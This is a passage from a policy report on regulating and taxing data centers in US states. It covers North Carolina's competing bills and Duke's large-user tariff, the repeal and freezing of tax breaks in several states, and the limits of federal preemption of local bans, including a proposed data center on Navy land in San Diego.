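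The strongest evidence for an increase comes from PJM, a grid operator that holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. Utilities pass the cost on to their customers. PJM's independent market monitor reran three auctions, covering mid-2025 to mid-2028, without the existing and forecast demand from data centers. It attributed about $23 billion, nearly half the auctions' total cost, to data centers. Some of that money pays for capacity to serve data centers that may never open, because the auctions take place before anyone knows which forecasts were right.

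Virginia's legislative audit commission concluded in December 2024 that data centers were paying their fair share under the rates then in force. It also estimated that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household bill from the utility Dominion by 2040. Even if rates divide current costs fairly, they can rise when new power plants cost more than existing ones.

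Most of North Carolina lies outside PJM, so a jump in PJM's auction prices has little direct effect on Duke's customers. Inside Climate News' *A New N.C. Ratepayer Bill Puts the Brakes on Data Centers* attributes the rate increases Duke sought in 2026 largely to fuel costs and building fossil-fuel infrastructure. Data centers may account for part of that construction, but there is no good estimate of how much. Concern about future bills is better supported. Consumer advocates told WRAL, a Raleigh broadcaster, that Duke might build for data centers that use less power than planned or never arrive.

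### SB 730, the Republican alternative

The North Carolina House never voted on HB 1063. It passed SB 730 instead, a bill that sounds similar but is weaker on data centers and goes much further on energy policy. Its text, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2025), differs from HB 1063 on most of the main points:

| | HB 1063 | SB 730 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 40 MW, or one billion liters of water a year | 100 MW |
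| New approval | Certificate from the utilities commission | None, but the developer must give the local government a site assessment |
| On-site clean power | At least 25% of peak demand | A study of whether large users should generate some of their own power |
| Evaporative cooling | Banned | Banned for new projects |
| Electricity costs | Full marginal cost, under approved rates | Contracts that recover the utility's incremental costs |
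| Existing data centers | Need an approved rate from 2029 | Keep their current contracts |
| Annual reporting | Each data center's power and water use, in public | Each data center's contracted and actual power demand, through the utility |
| Coal, gas and nuclear plants | No provisions | No large coal or gas plant may retire until a new nuclear plant has a state certificate |

Both bills would cover the 300 MW project, but SB 730 would not cover a 60 MW data center. Cyndie Roberson of the National Coalition Against Cryptomining praised the bill to Inside Climate News but wanted its threshold cut to 50 MW. She had moved away from a cabin in western North Carolina to escape a 50 MW site and others like it.

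**Site assessments.** Under SB 730, a developer must study how a data center's noise will affect homes and schools within 500 feet of the property line before a local government grants a rezoning, special permit or building permit. The local government may also ask for studies of water, air quality, heat, farmland, parks, forests and historic sites. The bill sets no noise limit, so officials would compare the results with their local noise ordinance, if they have one. Roberson recommended studying noise up to a mile away, because low-frequency sound can carry that far.

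**Cooling.** The developer must promise to use a closed-loop or liquid cooling system that minimizes water use, and the Department of Environmental Quality must ban evaporative cooling. The ban would not apply to projects that already had any local approval or state permit when the department's rules took effect. A developer who had farmland rezoned before then could still use evaporative cooling, even if construction was years away.

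**Utility contracts.** Each contract must include a minimum bill, protection against default and early termination, and a term long enough for the utility to recover its incremental costs. Lawmakers removed an earlier draft's 15-year minimum on June 2, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 730* (2026). The new wording could produce a longer contract for an expensive power plant, but it also gives the utility and the data center more room to argue about what is long enough. They must file the contract with the commission but may mark parts of it confidential. Customers could not read those parts, though the Public Staff, the state agency that represents them before the commission, could.

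**Foreign ownership and land.** The bill bars the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, along with most of those countries' citizens and companies, from buying large data centers or the land under them. It exempts small shareholdings, foreign citizens living in the US and companies that federal security reviewers have cleared. Existing owners could keep their property but would have to register it. These rules address security, not power or water supplies. The bill also forbids the use of eminent domain (the power to take private land for public purposes) to acquire a data center site.

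The data center industry objected to the cooling mandate, the contract terms and a ban on local incentives. Manufacturers worried that a factory with a lot of computing equipment might count as a data center, according to WFAE's *NC House advances bill addressing data center development, mandating new nuclear plant*. The version that passed exempts equipment used only to support a business that mainly does something other than run a data center, which should protect most factories.

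### The coal, nuclear and climate provisions

Most of the controversy over SB 730 came from its second part, which would stop the commission from letting a utility retire any baseload plant, or any plant above 100 MW whose output can be adjusted on demand, until the state has certified a new nuclear plant of at least 1,000 MW. The nuclear plant would not have to be finished. Duke has planned to start closing its remaining North Carolina coal plants in 2031 and to close the last two in 2040, so a delay in certifying the nuclear plant could keep coal plants running longer.

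Representative Dean Arp, a Republican who led the work on the bill, wants reliable, affordable power for a growing state. Keeping existing plants until a replacement is on the way reduces the risk of a shortage. Representative Brandon Lofton, a Democrat, asked why the commission shouldn't remain free to choose the cheapest option. Arp answered that Lofton should help get nuclear power sooner.

Lofton's question is a good one for a bill meant to protect ratepayers. Old coal plants are expensive to maintain, and Georgia's two newest reactors cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Inside Climate News cites federal figures from 2023 that put advanced nuclear power at $110 per megawatt-hour and solar at $55, although the solar figure excludes the cost of supplying power at night. The 1,000 MW minimum would also exclude a single small reactor of the kind Duke is considering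 for Belews Creek. If the clause raised Duke's costs, households could lose more from it than they gained from the contract rules.

SB 730 would also offer faster permit reviews to energy projects, including gas pipelines, and commission a study of how the state's 2050 goal of carbon neutrality for power plants affects customers' bills. Critics expect opponents of the goal to use the study to argue for repeal. The study would also recommend, by May 2027, how to keep the costs of large users off other customers' bills and whether to require large users to generate some of their own power or cut back during shortages. HB 1063 would already have settled how to allocate those costs and whether to require large users to generate power.

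### The vote and what followed

The North Carolina House passed SB 730 on June 3, 2026 by 69 votes to 44. Skibell (2026), in *Stringent data center bill clears North Carolina state House*, reports that two Democrats joined Republicans in voting for it. Several of the Democrats who spoke supported the data center rules but not the rest of the bill. Representative Pricey Harrison told Inside Climate News, referring to the first part of the bill, "I couldn't ask for more in this political climate." In 2025, Harrison had cosponsored a narrower bill on costs with a Democrat and a Republican, but it never left committee.

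Opponents moved to separate the data center rules from the energy provisions. According to the North Carolina General Assembly's official history, the motion failed 49 to 63, and the majority set aside five amendments without voting on their substance. The data center rules might have passed easily on their own, since Republicans wanted them and many Democrats liked them. Combining them with the energy provisions made Democrats choose between voting against popular protections and voting for coal.

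The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 730 in 2025, so it only had to accept the House's changes. It sent them to its Rules Committee on June 8, and they were still there in late November. HB 1063 went to the House Rules Committee on April 28, according to the UNC School of Government, and the committee had not acted on it by the time the House took up SB 730. If either bill fails to pass before the legislature's term ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

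### Duke's new rate for large users

North Carolina's utilities commission can set rates without either bill. When Duke signed the White House pledge in July, Governor Josh Stein and Attorney General Jeff Jackson, both Democrats, asked the company to put the same promise into a large-load tariff. Such a tariff sets rates and terms for very large customers, and the commission can enforce it. McLaughlin reports that Duke had agreed that week to a fast-track process for writing one, as part of a proposed settlement over its general rates.

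In October, Duke reached an agreement with data center operators and some customer advocates. WSOC-TV's *Data center companies agree with Duke Energy and customer advocates to pay* (2026) reports that it applies to projects of 50 MW or more, half SB 730's threshold. Turner's *Duke Energy comes to an agreement on long-sought large load tariff* (2026) reports that environmental groups thought it fell short on some key points. Winckler's *Duke Energy proposal fails to hold data centers accountable*, written for the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, calls for stronger consumer protections that would track the costs data centers cause. Without such tracking, it is hard to check whether data centers pay their full cost.

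On November 16, the commission revised the terms for large data centers and raised Duke's general rates, according to EconoTimes' *North Carolina Approves Duke Rate Hikes, Revises Data Center Tariff* (2026). Averaged across all types of customers, rates will rise 3.7% a year for two years at Duke Energy Carolinas and 3.4% a year at Duke Energy Progress. When Duke Energy Carolinas proposed the same 3.7% in July, Jackson's office calculated that households would pay about 9.5% more over the two years.

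The tariff weakens the case for SB 730 because the bill's contract rules overlap with it. But a statute would be harder to loosen, since only the legislature could change it, whereas the commission can loosen the tariff in a later case. A statute could also ban evaporative cooling, require a noise study or make a data center publish its water use, which an electricity tariff cannot do.

### Rules in other states

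Oregon and Texas took quite different approaches in laws enacted in 2025. Oregon's POWER Act mainly governs who pays. It puts data centers and cryptocurrency mines above 20 MW in their own rate class at the state's investor-owned utilities and requires contracts of at least ten years. A 300 MW project in this class would have to pay for the equipment built to serve it, and the long contract would reduce the risk that other customers end up paying instead. But ten years may not be enough if the utility recovers the cost of a power plant over 30 years.

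Texas focused on reliability. Its Senate Bill 6 covers new connections of 75 MW or more. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study of their connection and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state, which should discourage them from requesting power at several sites when they plan to build at only one. The grid operator can also order newer large users to cut their demand in an emergency. Because this limit applies only in emergencies, it may barely disrupt a data center with backup generators, while helping other customers avoid blackouts.

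Other states have struggled to finish similar bills. New Jersey legislators sent their governor a bill that covers existing data centers as well as new ones of at least 50 MW (Lutz, 2026, *New Jersey lawmakers send data center tariff bill to governor*). Rules that apply only to new customers leave out the data centers that are already adding to demand. In Illinois, a bill also called the POWER Act would make data centers report their water and energy use and meet new standards. *Data center inaction* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that negotiations broke down during the legislature's fall session and will continue after it. The industry and its critics have more to disagree about in a bill that regulates water, power and transparency together than in one that creates a new rate class.

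Pennsylvania's law, as McGuireWoods describes it, goes further than those of Oregon and Texas because it makes state permits depend on self-funded energy infrastructure and local consent. The funding requirement leaves open how to divide the cost of a power line that also serves other customers. A community can stop the state from approving a project by withholding consent, a power that neither North Carolina bill would provide.

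The developer of the 300 MW project could offer to pay for every plant and line and still fail if the town refused consent. This could matter especially in Pennsylvania, because a town whose zoning must allow data centers somewhere might still be able to refuse consent to a particular one. Developers would probably challenge a refusal given without reasons, and the courts would then have to decide how much freedom the consent requirement gives a town beyond its zoning powers.

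## Ending tax breaks for data centers

Legislators who can't agree on water limits or power contracts may still agree to stop subsidizing data centers. Withdrawing a tax break doesn't change zoning rules or permits, so a developer willing to pay the tax can still build. When Ohio stopped taking applications for its exemption in May 2026, the official announcement stated that the step "is not a data center ban" (printed in The Highland County Press, 2026).

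States and local governments offer four main kinds of help:

- **Sales-tax exemption on equipment.** The company pays no sales tax on servers, generators, cooling systems and similar purchases. The exemption also covers use tax, which states charge on goods bought elsewhere.
- **Exemption on electricity.** The company pays no sales tax on its power bills.
- **Local property-tax abatement.** A city or county forgives or refunds part of the tax on the land, buildings and equipment for some years.
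- **State grants.** The state gives cash or pays for roads and pipes, usually in return for a promised number of jobs.

A legislature can repeal a tax break for everyone on a set date or phase it out over several years. It can also freeze the program, which shuts out new applicants but usually lets existing data centers keep the break, or forbid cities and counties to make their own deals. A company that has already built a data center cares most about whether the legislature repeals or freezes the break, since only a repeal raises its taxes.

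### What North Carolina gives up

Until summer 2026, North Carolina exempted equipment and electricity from tax for data centers whose owners or tenants invested at least $75 million within five years. The state budget then ended the electricity exemption, but the equipment exemption remains. Companies that claim it must meet wage standards and provide health insurance, but they don't have to create any particular number of jobs. Legislative staff estimated in 2015 that the exemption would cost $4 million a year.

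Nobody knows the actual cost, because companies do not have to report how much they claim. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Sales & Use Tax Exemptions for Data Centers* (2026) estimated it from industry data in April, before the budget passed. Existing data centers, with about 800 MW of capacity, were saving about $20 million a year on electricity and $25 million to $37 million on replacement equipment. Developers had proposed or begun another 6,300 MW. If they built all of it with both exemptions in place, they would save $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion on equipment during construction and $365 million to $468 million a year after that.

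Servers account for much of this because they wear out or become obsolete quickly. The department assumes that companies replace them every 5.5 years. The state's sales tax rate is 4.75%, according to the North Carolina Department of Revenue's *Current Sales and Use Tax Rates*, so a company that buys $1 billion of servers saves:

- First purchase: $1 billion × 4.75% = $47.5 million in state tax
- Replacement after 5.5 years, at the same price: another $47.5 million
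- Total after one replacement: $95 million

A data center that ran for 20 years would buy four sets of equipment, and the state would forgo $190 million. At a combined state and local rate of 7%, which applies in many counties, local governments would also forgo $22.5 million on each set. The Commerce Department's equipment estimates also imply a rate of about 7%, so local governments would receive roughly a third of the estimated revenue if the exemption ended.

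The estimates may be far too low for AI data centers. The department assumes $3.5 million to $5.3 million of eligible equipment per megawatt, so $1 billion would equip a data center of about 190 to 290 MW. But Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI capacity includes about $35 billion of Nvidia products. At that price, the 300 MW project on farmland would need $10.5 billion of chips and related equipment, and the state would forgo about $500 million on the first set alone. Huang has an interest in a high figure, and some of the planned data centers will use cheaper machines, but the state could still be giving up several times what it estimates.

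### The competing plans

North Carolina's politicians mostly agreed in 2026 that the breaks were too generous. They disagreed about which to end and how quickly:

| Measure | Electricity exemption | Equipment exemption | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 1063 | Ends January 1, 2027 | Ends January 1, 2027 | Never left a House committee |
| SB 730 | No change | No change | Passed the House, waiting in a Senate committee |
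| Governor Stein's plan | Ends with 2026 | Closes to new applicants with 2026, ends for everyone with 2032 | Mostly not adopted |
| State budget | Repealed from summer 2026 | No change | Law |

HB 1063 would have ended the exemptions most abruptly. Its repeal covered all sales from January 1, 2027, with no exception for data centers built in expectation of them. A bipartisan group of House members filed a separate repeal, HB 1213, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for H 1213 (2025-2026)* (2026). HB 1213 left out the power and water rules.

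HB 1063 would also bar data centers from state economic development grants, though this would probably change little. According to the North Carolina Office of the Governor's *Sales & Use Tax Exemptions for Data Centers* (2026), data centers bring so few jobs that recent projects either did not apply for the state's discretionary incentives or did not receive them.

Both bills would stop local governments from offering incentives to data centers. HB 1063 would forbid abatements, rebates, grants and other financial assistance to data centers of any size, though a town could still extend a water line to one on the terms it offers other businesses. SB 730 would cover only data centers of 100 MW or more that have no local approval or state permit when the bill becomes law. It would also exempt signed incentive agreements. HB 1063 has no such exemption, so a county that had promised a company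 ten years of payments could have to choose between obeying the new law and honoring its contract.

Representative Dean Arp defended SB 730's ban by arguing that one town's incentives can affect electricity rates well beyond the town. A ban would also prevent a developer from playing two North Carolina counties against each other, though the developer could still play one against a county in South Carolina. But a county could lose a project it wants. Representative Ray Jeffers warned that a ban might stop a company from coming to a site if its plans there were not yet settled, as WHQR's *NC bill proposes data center regulations* (2026) reported.

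SB 730 did not change the much larger sales-tax exemptions. Representative Tim Longest, a sponsor of HB 1063, drafted the North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment Senate Bill 730* (2026) to add a full repeal, but the version the House passed does not include it.

Stein's plan was more gradual. Public Radio East's *Gov. Stein proposes phasing out North Carolina's tax incentives for data centers* (2026) describes its four parts:

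1. The electricity exemption would end at the close of 2026.
2. Companies would have until the same date to apply for the other exemptions.
3. Those that applied in 2026 would have to invest their $75 million by the end of 2028.
4. All the exemptions would expire at the end of 2032.

The final date falls 5.5 years after mid-2027. A company that bought $1 billion of servers in 2028 would pay no tax on them but would pay tax on their replacements, unless it replaced them early, before that date. The state would forgo $47.5 million once instead of every few years. Closing applications in 2026 could have set off a rush to apply, though the 2028 investment deadline would have excluded developers who had little more than an idea.

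The Data Center Coalition responded that the plan "sends a signal that North Carolina is closed for business" (Skibell, 2026, *Data centers push back on North Carolina's tax plan*). Rob Corradi of Amazon told the state's energy task force that companies had invested or pledged billions of dollars on the understanding that the tax rules would stay as they were, and that changing them could damage the state's reputation.

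Corradi's complaint is a good argument against HB 1063's repeal, which would have given companies about eight months' notice from the day of filing. It is much weaker against Stein's plan, which gave existing data centers more than six years before their equipment exemption ended. South Carolina's and Georgia's exemptions are also due to expire in 2032, so a company that left North Carolina for either state would face the same deadline.

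### What the budget changed

Legislators agreed to end the tax exemption for data centers' electricity in the budget but left at least two other tax breaks in place, according to Skibell (2026) in *North Carolina budget deal would trim but not eliminate data center tax*. Stein signed the budget, Senate Bill 257, on July 7, 2026. A companion law, House Bill 56, gave companies a short grace period. The tax applies to billing periods that start on or after August 6, according to the North Carolina Department of Revenue's *Important Notice* (2026).

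EY's *North Carolina repeals sales and use tax exemption for electricity* (2026) gives the rate as 7% statewide. The Commerce Department calculates that a single-tenant 50 MW data center would spend about $20 million a year on power and pay $1.4 million in tax on it. The 300 MW project, with six times the demand, would pay about $8.4 million a year. By the department's estimates, the repeal recovers between a third and just under half of the exemptions' annual value, but none of the tax on equipment for new data centers.

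The electricity exemption was also the hardest to defend politically, because the largest companies had just promised in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge to pay the full cost of their power. House Speaker Destin Hall, a Republican, said data centers "ought to pay the same tax as any other business". He could try to extend that principle to equipment in 2027.

Companies must now report every quarter how much tax they pay on electricity, with the first report due on October 30, 2026. The state can use the tax rate to calculate what each data center spends on power. But the requirement does not cover the equipment exemption, so the state still won't know the cost of the larger tax break. Virginia and Georgia collect annual figures on their own equipment exemptions.

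Virginia made a similar compromise but charged more. Its budget kept the equipment exemption and imposed a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity, according to The National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). A 300 MW data center running at 75% of capacity, as the Commerce Department assumes, would owe about $21.7 million a year, more than twice the bill in North Carolina. Because so much of the industry is in Virginia, companies' response will be a useful test of how much tax they will accept.

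### Maine's LD 713

Maine withdrew two tax breaks from new data centers in April, the day before Governor Mills vetoed the LD 307 moratorium. LD 713 excludes data centers from the Business Equipment Tax Exemption, which spares most business equipment from local property tax, and from the Dirigo business incentive program. It applies to data centers that start operating on or after August 1, 2026, according to the Maine Legislature's fiscal note (2026). The Legislature could not estimate the effect on revenue.

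Towns stand to gain the most from LD 713. Under the equipment exemption, the state repays a town only half of the property tax it loses (Maine Senate, *Sen. Grohoski champions new Maine law excluding data centers from tax exemption*, 2026). If a town taxes property at 1.5% and a data center has $200 million of equipment, the tax would be $3 million a year. With the exemption, the town would receive $1.5 million, all from the state. Under LD 713, the company would pay the full $3 million, though the amount would fall as the equipment loses value.

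The proposed data center at the old paper mill in Jay shows how a tax-break ban differs from a moratorium. The veto of the moratorium let the project continue, but on a plain reading of LD 713, it will get no tax exemption for its equipment if it opens now.

LD 713 leaves other incentives available, including tax increment financing, which lets a town return some of the new property tax revenue to a developer. The law requires the state's economic development department to study these incentives and report by November 4, 2026, so the next legislature can decide whether to limit them.

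### Freezes in other states

Arizona, Illinois and Ohio all froze their programs in mid-2026. Oregon did the same with a property-tax break. The freezes look alike to a new applicant, but some would be much easier to undo:

| State | What new data centers cannot get | Who imposed the freeze | When it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Sales-tax exemption on equipment | Legislature and governor, by law | June 30, 2029 |
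| Illinois | Agreements for state tax incentives | Governor, by administrative order | When the governor decides |
| Ohio | Sales-tax exemption | Governor and state tax credit board | After the governor leaves office in January 2027 |
| Oregon | Property-tax breaks in enterprise zones | Legislature and governor, by law | 90 days after the 2027 legislative session |

**Arizona's** freeze is the most secure. KPMG's *Arizona* (2026) reports that the state will accept no applications for three years from July 1, 2026. Data centers that had already qualified keep exemptions lasting up to ten years, so the state will continue to lose revenue well after the freeze begins. The program reopens in 2029 unless legislators act again.

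**Illinois** stopped making new agreements on the same date. Governor JB Pritzker called on legislators to pass broader rules on data centers in the fall, Capitol News Illinois reported. Negotiations over the state's POWER Act broke down during the fall session, according to Dougherty. The pause is not written into law, according to Greenberg Traurig, so Pritzker can offer to end it in negotiations. Climate Jobs Illinois, a coalition of labor unions, called the pause "shortsighted" and told E&E News (*Pritzker hits pause on Illinois data center subsidies*) that other states would take the investment and jobs.

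**Ohio** had the sharpest change in cost. Fortune (2026) reported that in 2024 the state expected its exemption to cost $136 million in fiscal 2025. TechRadar puts the revenue lost in 2025 at close to $1.6 billion, nearly 12 times as much, although the two figures may not cover the same 12 months. Governor Mike DeWine vetoed a repeal in 2025. WYSU's *DeWine* (2026) reports that he still supports data centers but told reporters in August that the freeze would continue until he left office. His successor can therefore reopen the state program without the legislature's approval. A bill that would have limited local abatements to 50% failed before the legislature's summer break.

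Oregon's freeze covers only the state's largest property-tax program and gives the governor's advisory committee time to study the industry, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026).

As of July 1, 2026, Washington State no longer exempts replacement servers in rural data centers from sales and use tax, according to the Washington State Department of Revenue's *Modification to sales and use tax exemption for rural data centers*. Governor Bob Ferguson wants to end the remaining exemption for new data centers. Ferguson's office expects the first change to raise $60 million a year and the second a little over $25 million, according to Robinson (2026), in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*. In New York, Governor Hochul plans a bill for 2027 to end state and local tax breaks, according to French (2026), in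 *Hochul goes after tax incentives for data centers*.

Some states expanded their tax breaks instead. In 2025 Kansas created a 20-year tax exemption for data centers that invest more than $250 million, and Michigan extended its own, though both states attached environmental conditions.

### Would the projects have come anyway?

The case for incentives depends on three premises: that data centers would go elsewhere without them, that the centers bring jobs, and that the centers bring enough other tax revenue to make up for the tax breaks.

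State estimates of how many projects would go elsewhere without tax exemptions vary widely. The North Carolina governor's office cites a report for Georgia's state auditors that found 70% of Georgia's data centers would have come without the exemption. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using Virginia's exemption would not have come without it. Neither state could observe what companies would have done without an exemption, so both figures rest on assumptions about how sensitive companies are to cost.

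Under its data center exemption, North Carolina forgoes $47.5 million in state tax on every $1 billion of servers. If 90% of such purchases depend on the exemption, the state gives up about $53 million for each $1 billion it attracts. If only 30% do, it gives up about $158 million, because most of the tax break goes to companies that would have come anyway.

Georgia's figure probably fits current conditions better. When the Virginia commission made its estimate, developers could find power in many states, and a tax of several percent on their main expense could easily determine which of two sites they chose. Power is now scarce, and the North Carolina governor's office reports that almost all data center companies name "speed to power", the time it takes to get electricity, as their first concern. A company that can open two years earlier in one state has a strong reason to accept that state's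 sales tax. The tax could still determine the choice between two sites that can offer power on the same date.

Whether a state would lose developers by ending its exemption depends partly on what other states do. If North Carolina alone ended its exemption, a developer could choose from more than 30 states that still had one, but moving would save the developer little if neighboring states ended theirs too. More than a dozen states were curtailing or rewriting their exemptions by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026). Each state therefore risks less by ending its exemption now than it would have a few years ago.

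The freezes themselves offer little evidence so far. Most took effect in June or July, and projects that already had exemptions can keep them, so any loss of investment would not show up in construction for some time.

### Jobs and other revenue

Data centers create many construction jobs but few permanent ones. Virginia's audit commission reported in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 50 people full time, while about 1,500 may work on the site at the peak of construction. States' job requirements for tax exemptions are correspondingly low. According to the Commerce Department, Illinois requires at least 20 new jobs and a $250 million investment, and Georgia's minimum ranges from 5 to 25 jobs.

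Illinois gives a rough idea of the cost per job. Its incentives saved 27 data centers more than $983 million from 2020 to 2024, according to CBS News' *Gov. JB Pritzker suspends tax breaks for data centers, urges more discussion*. If each had created only the 20 jobs the state requires, the cost would have been about $1.8 million per job. The data centers may well have created more, but they would have needed about 9,830 permanent jobs for the cost to fall to $100,000 per job.

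The industry uses much larger numbers. According to WHQR's *Gov. Stein asks energy task force to consider overhaul or elimination* (2026), a PwC report for the Data Center Coalition found that the industry supported 87,380 jobs in North Carolina in 2023 and produced $939 million in state and local taxes. The state had only about 800 MW of data centers even at the end of 2025, so this would be more than 100 jobs per megawatt, or about 33,000 jobs for the 300 MW project. Counts of "supported" jobs normally include jobs at suppliers and at the shops where workers spend their wages, and they are little help in estimating how many jobs would disappear without a tax break.

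Industry representatives also argue that the exemption leads companies to replace servers more often, which creates work for local contractors. That is plausible, but installing servers in a finished building takes far fewer people than constructing it, and the state forgoes the tax on each replacement.

The industry's best argument is the property tax it pays. A data center contains a lot of expensive equipment to tax and no residents who need local schools. Virginia's state audit commission found that the industry supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in localities with established data center markets. A rural county with little other industry might reasonably want that money even if the project brought only 50 jobs.

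But that property tax revenue supports a state sales-tax exemption only if the exemption attracted the project, and it is a poor argument for local abatements, which give up the same revenue. The state bears most of the cost of the sales-tax exemption, while the host county collects the property tax. A county commissioner and a state budget writer can therefore disagree about whether a data center's exemption was worth it.

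## Whether a higher government can override local bans

If a county bans data centers that its state or the federal government wants, the higher government can sometimes replace the county's rule with its own, which is called preemption. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts valid federal law above state and local law, and states have similar power over their own cities and counties. As of early December 2026, no federal law cancels a local ban on data centers on private land. States can usually override a local ban more easily than the federal government can, though few have done so.

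### The forms of preemption

Federal law can displace a state or local rule in three ways:

- **Express preemption.** Congress writes into a statute that states and localities may not do something. Richman (2002), in *Local Government, Federalism, and the Telecommunications Revolution*, quotes an example from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, under which no state or local rule may "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone from offering telecommunications service.
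- **Field preemption.** Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. The safety of nuclear reactors is the usual example.
- **Conflict preemption.** A company can't obey both the federal rule and the state one, or the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

Mondaq's *State regulation of data centers* predicts that companies will claim both express and implied (field and conflict) preemption, including under the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A developer facing a county moratorium today would probably lose on all of these claims. The 1996 act is a weak basis for a claim because a company can offer telecommunications service in a county without building a data center there. Congress has not regulated data center siting enough to occupy the field. A conflict claim requires a federal statute whose purpose the moratorium frustrates, but the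 strongest statements that the country needs data centers appear in presidential orders and speeches rather than in statutes.

A 1983 nuclear power case suggests that a state's pause on an industry may survive even if a federal statute promotes that industry. California had halted new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*, the Supreme Court agreed that reactor safety was for the federal government to regulate and that Congress wanted to promote nuclear power. It upheld the halt anyway, because California had justified it on economic grounds. New York's pause on data centers rests largely on concerns about electricity and water, which states have long regulated, and Congress has passed no comparable law to promote data centers.

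### Why an executive order is not enough

A president can tell federal agencies how to use the powers Congress has given them, but can't make rules for a county zoning board unless one of those powers allows it. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order to seize steel mills during the Korean War because neither the Constitution nor a statute authorized it. If Trump signed an order canceling every data center moratorium, a county could keep enforcing its own, and a developer who sued would have to identify a statute that authorized the order. Agencies can sometimes preempt local rules by regulation, as the Federal Communications Commission has done with deadlines for local decisions on cell towers, but they also need authority from Congress.

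Some opponents of data centers worry that a president could use emergency powers to override zoning and permitting laws. AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* recommends that Congress explicitly prohibit this for data centers. The concern is reasonable because presidents have stretched emergency statutes before, but stretching them this far would be hard to defend. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets a president give government orders priority and finance production, but it does not expressly override zoning.

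Congress has more power than the president, but it may not order states to pass laws or make state and local officials run a federal program. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court applied this rule to county sheriffs whom Congress had told to check the backgrounds of gun buyers. The federal Ratepayer Protection Act avoids the problem because it would require states only to consider a standard, as NACo's *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act* explains.

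The Court explained in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that a federal law can preempt state law only if it regulates private parties, by giving them rights or duties, and not the states themselves. A statute ordering county boards to approve data centers would therefore probably fail. A statute letting any developer with a federal license build despite a local ban would have a much better chance. The difference is partly one of wording, but under a federal license, a federal agency would also have to study the noise, traffic and water use that a county board considers now, and hear from residents who object.

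### Four tests of federal power

How much Washington can do depends on what the state or local government has done:

| State or local measure | Can federal officials override it now? | What Congress could do |
|---|---|---|
| County moratorium on private land | No | Create a federal license that displaces local zoning |
| State pause on environmental permits | Mostly no | Displace state control over each permit |
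| Repeal of a state tax exemption | No | Exempt data centers from an ordinary state tax |
| City ban, with the data center on federal land | Largely yes | Nothing further, or give the city a veto |

The county moratorium is the simplest case, provided that courts accept data center siting as part of interstate commerce.

A state permit pause like New York's is harder to override because it involves several laws. States issue most Clean Air Act permits, and the act generally lets them set stricter limits than the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency can take over a state's permit program if the state fails to run it, but this is slow, and the state could argue that a temporary pause for a study is not a failure. A developer with a federal air permit might still need a wetlands permit under New York law.

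State taxes are the hardest measures for Congress to override, although it has limited them before. A 1976 law bars states from taxing railroads more heavily than other businesses, and a 1998 law stopped most taxes on internet access. A law against singling out data centers might block Virginia's tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, which applies only to them. It would not undo North Carolina's repeal of a special exemption from a general tax on electricity. To do that, Congress would have to exempt one industry from an ordinary state tax. Congress also could not make a legislature pay developers a grant.

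Congress could also offer states federal money on condition that they allow data centers. States could refuse it, and the Supreme Court held in 2012 that threatening to withdraw too much of a state's existing funding is unconstitutional coercion.

### The Navy's land in San Diego

Federal power is strongest on federal land, and San Diego may soon test it. The Navy's information warfare command, NAVWAR, has a 70-acre campus in the city's Midway District, much of it in obsolete World War II hangars. The Navy wants a private developer to build it new facilities in exchange for the right to develop the rest of the site. As of January 2024, the plan would give the developer a free 99-year ground lease, according to Lee & Associates, a real estate firm. The Navy described the private part as housing, shops and possibly a transit center.

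*Manchester Group Pitches Massive Data Center at NAVWAR Site* (Elmer, 2026) reported in October 2026 that developer Doug Manchester's firm had been talking to energy utilities about a 400 MW data center at the NAVWAR site. The development team acknowledged that it was considering one, according to *San Diego lawmakers oppose data center concept at NAVWAR campus* (Bowen, 2026).

Mayor Todd Gloria had proposed a temporary ban on large data centers, and the city council was expected to approve it on October 27, according to Voice of San Diego's *Trump Wants Data Centers on Military Land* (2026). But the city would be "near powerless" to stop a data center on the Navy's property, Elmer (2026) writes in *Trump Wants Data Centers on Federal Property Like NAVWAR Site*. The site is in the area of a city community plan, but Lee & Associates notes that local zoning and height limits do not apply to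 it.

The city and state would still have some influence, because a private company on federal land does not share all of the government's immunity. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest, while assuming that the state could not decide how the land was used. By that reasoning, a zoning ban would fail at NAVWAR, but the developer might well need a state air permit for its backup generators. It would also need a retail power connection, which the state regulates, and probably city water.

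The Navy must complete an environmental impact statement and issue a formal decision before construction begins. The U.S. Navy's *NAVWAR Navy OTC Revitalization* lists historic preservation and coastal protection laws among the others involved. California can object under the coastal law if the project conflicts with the state's coastal program, but it cannot veto the project, because the Navy must follow that program only as far as practicable.

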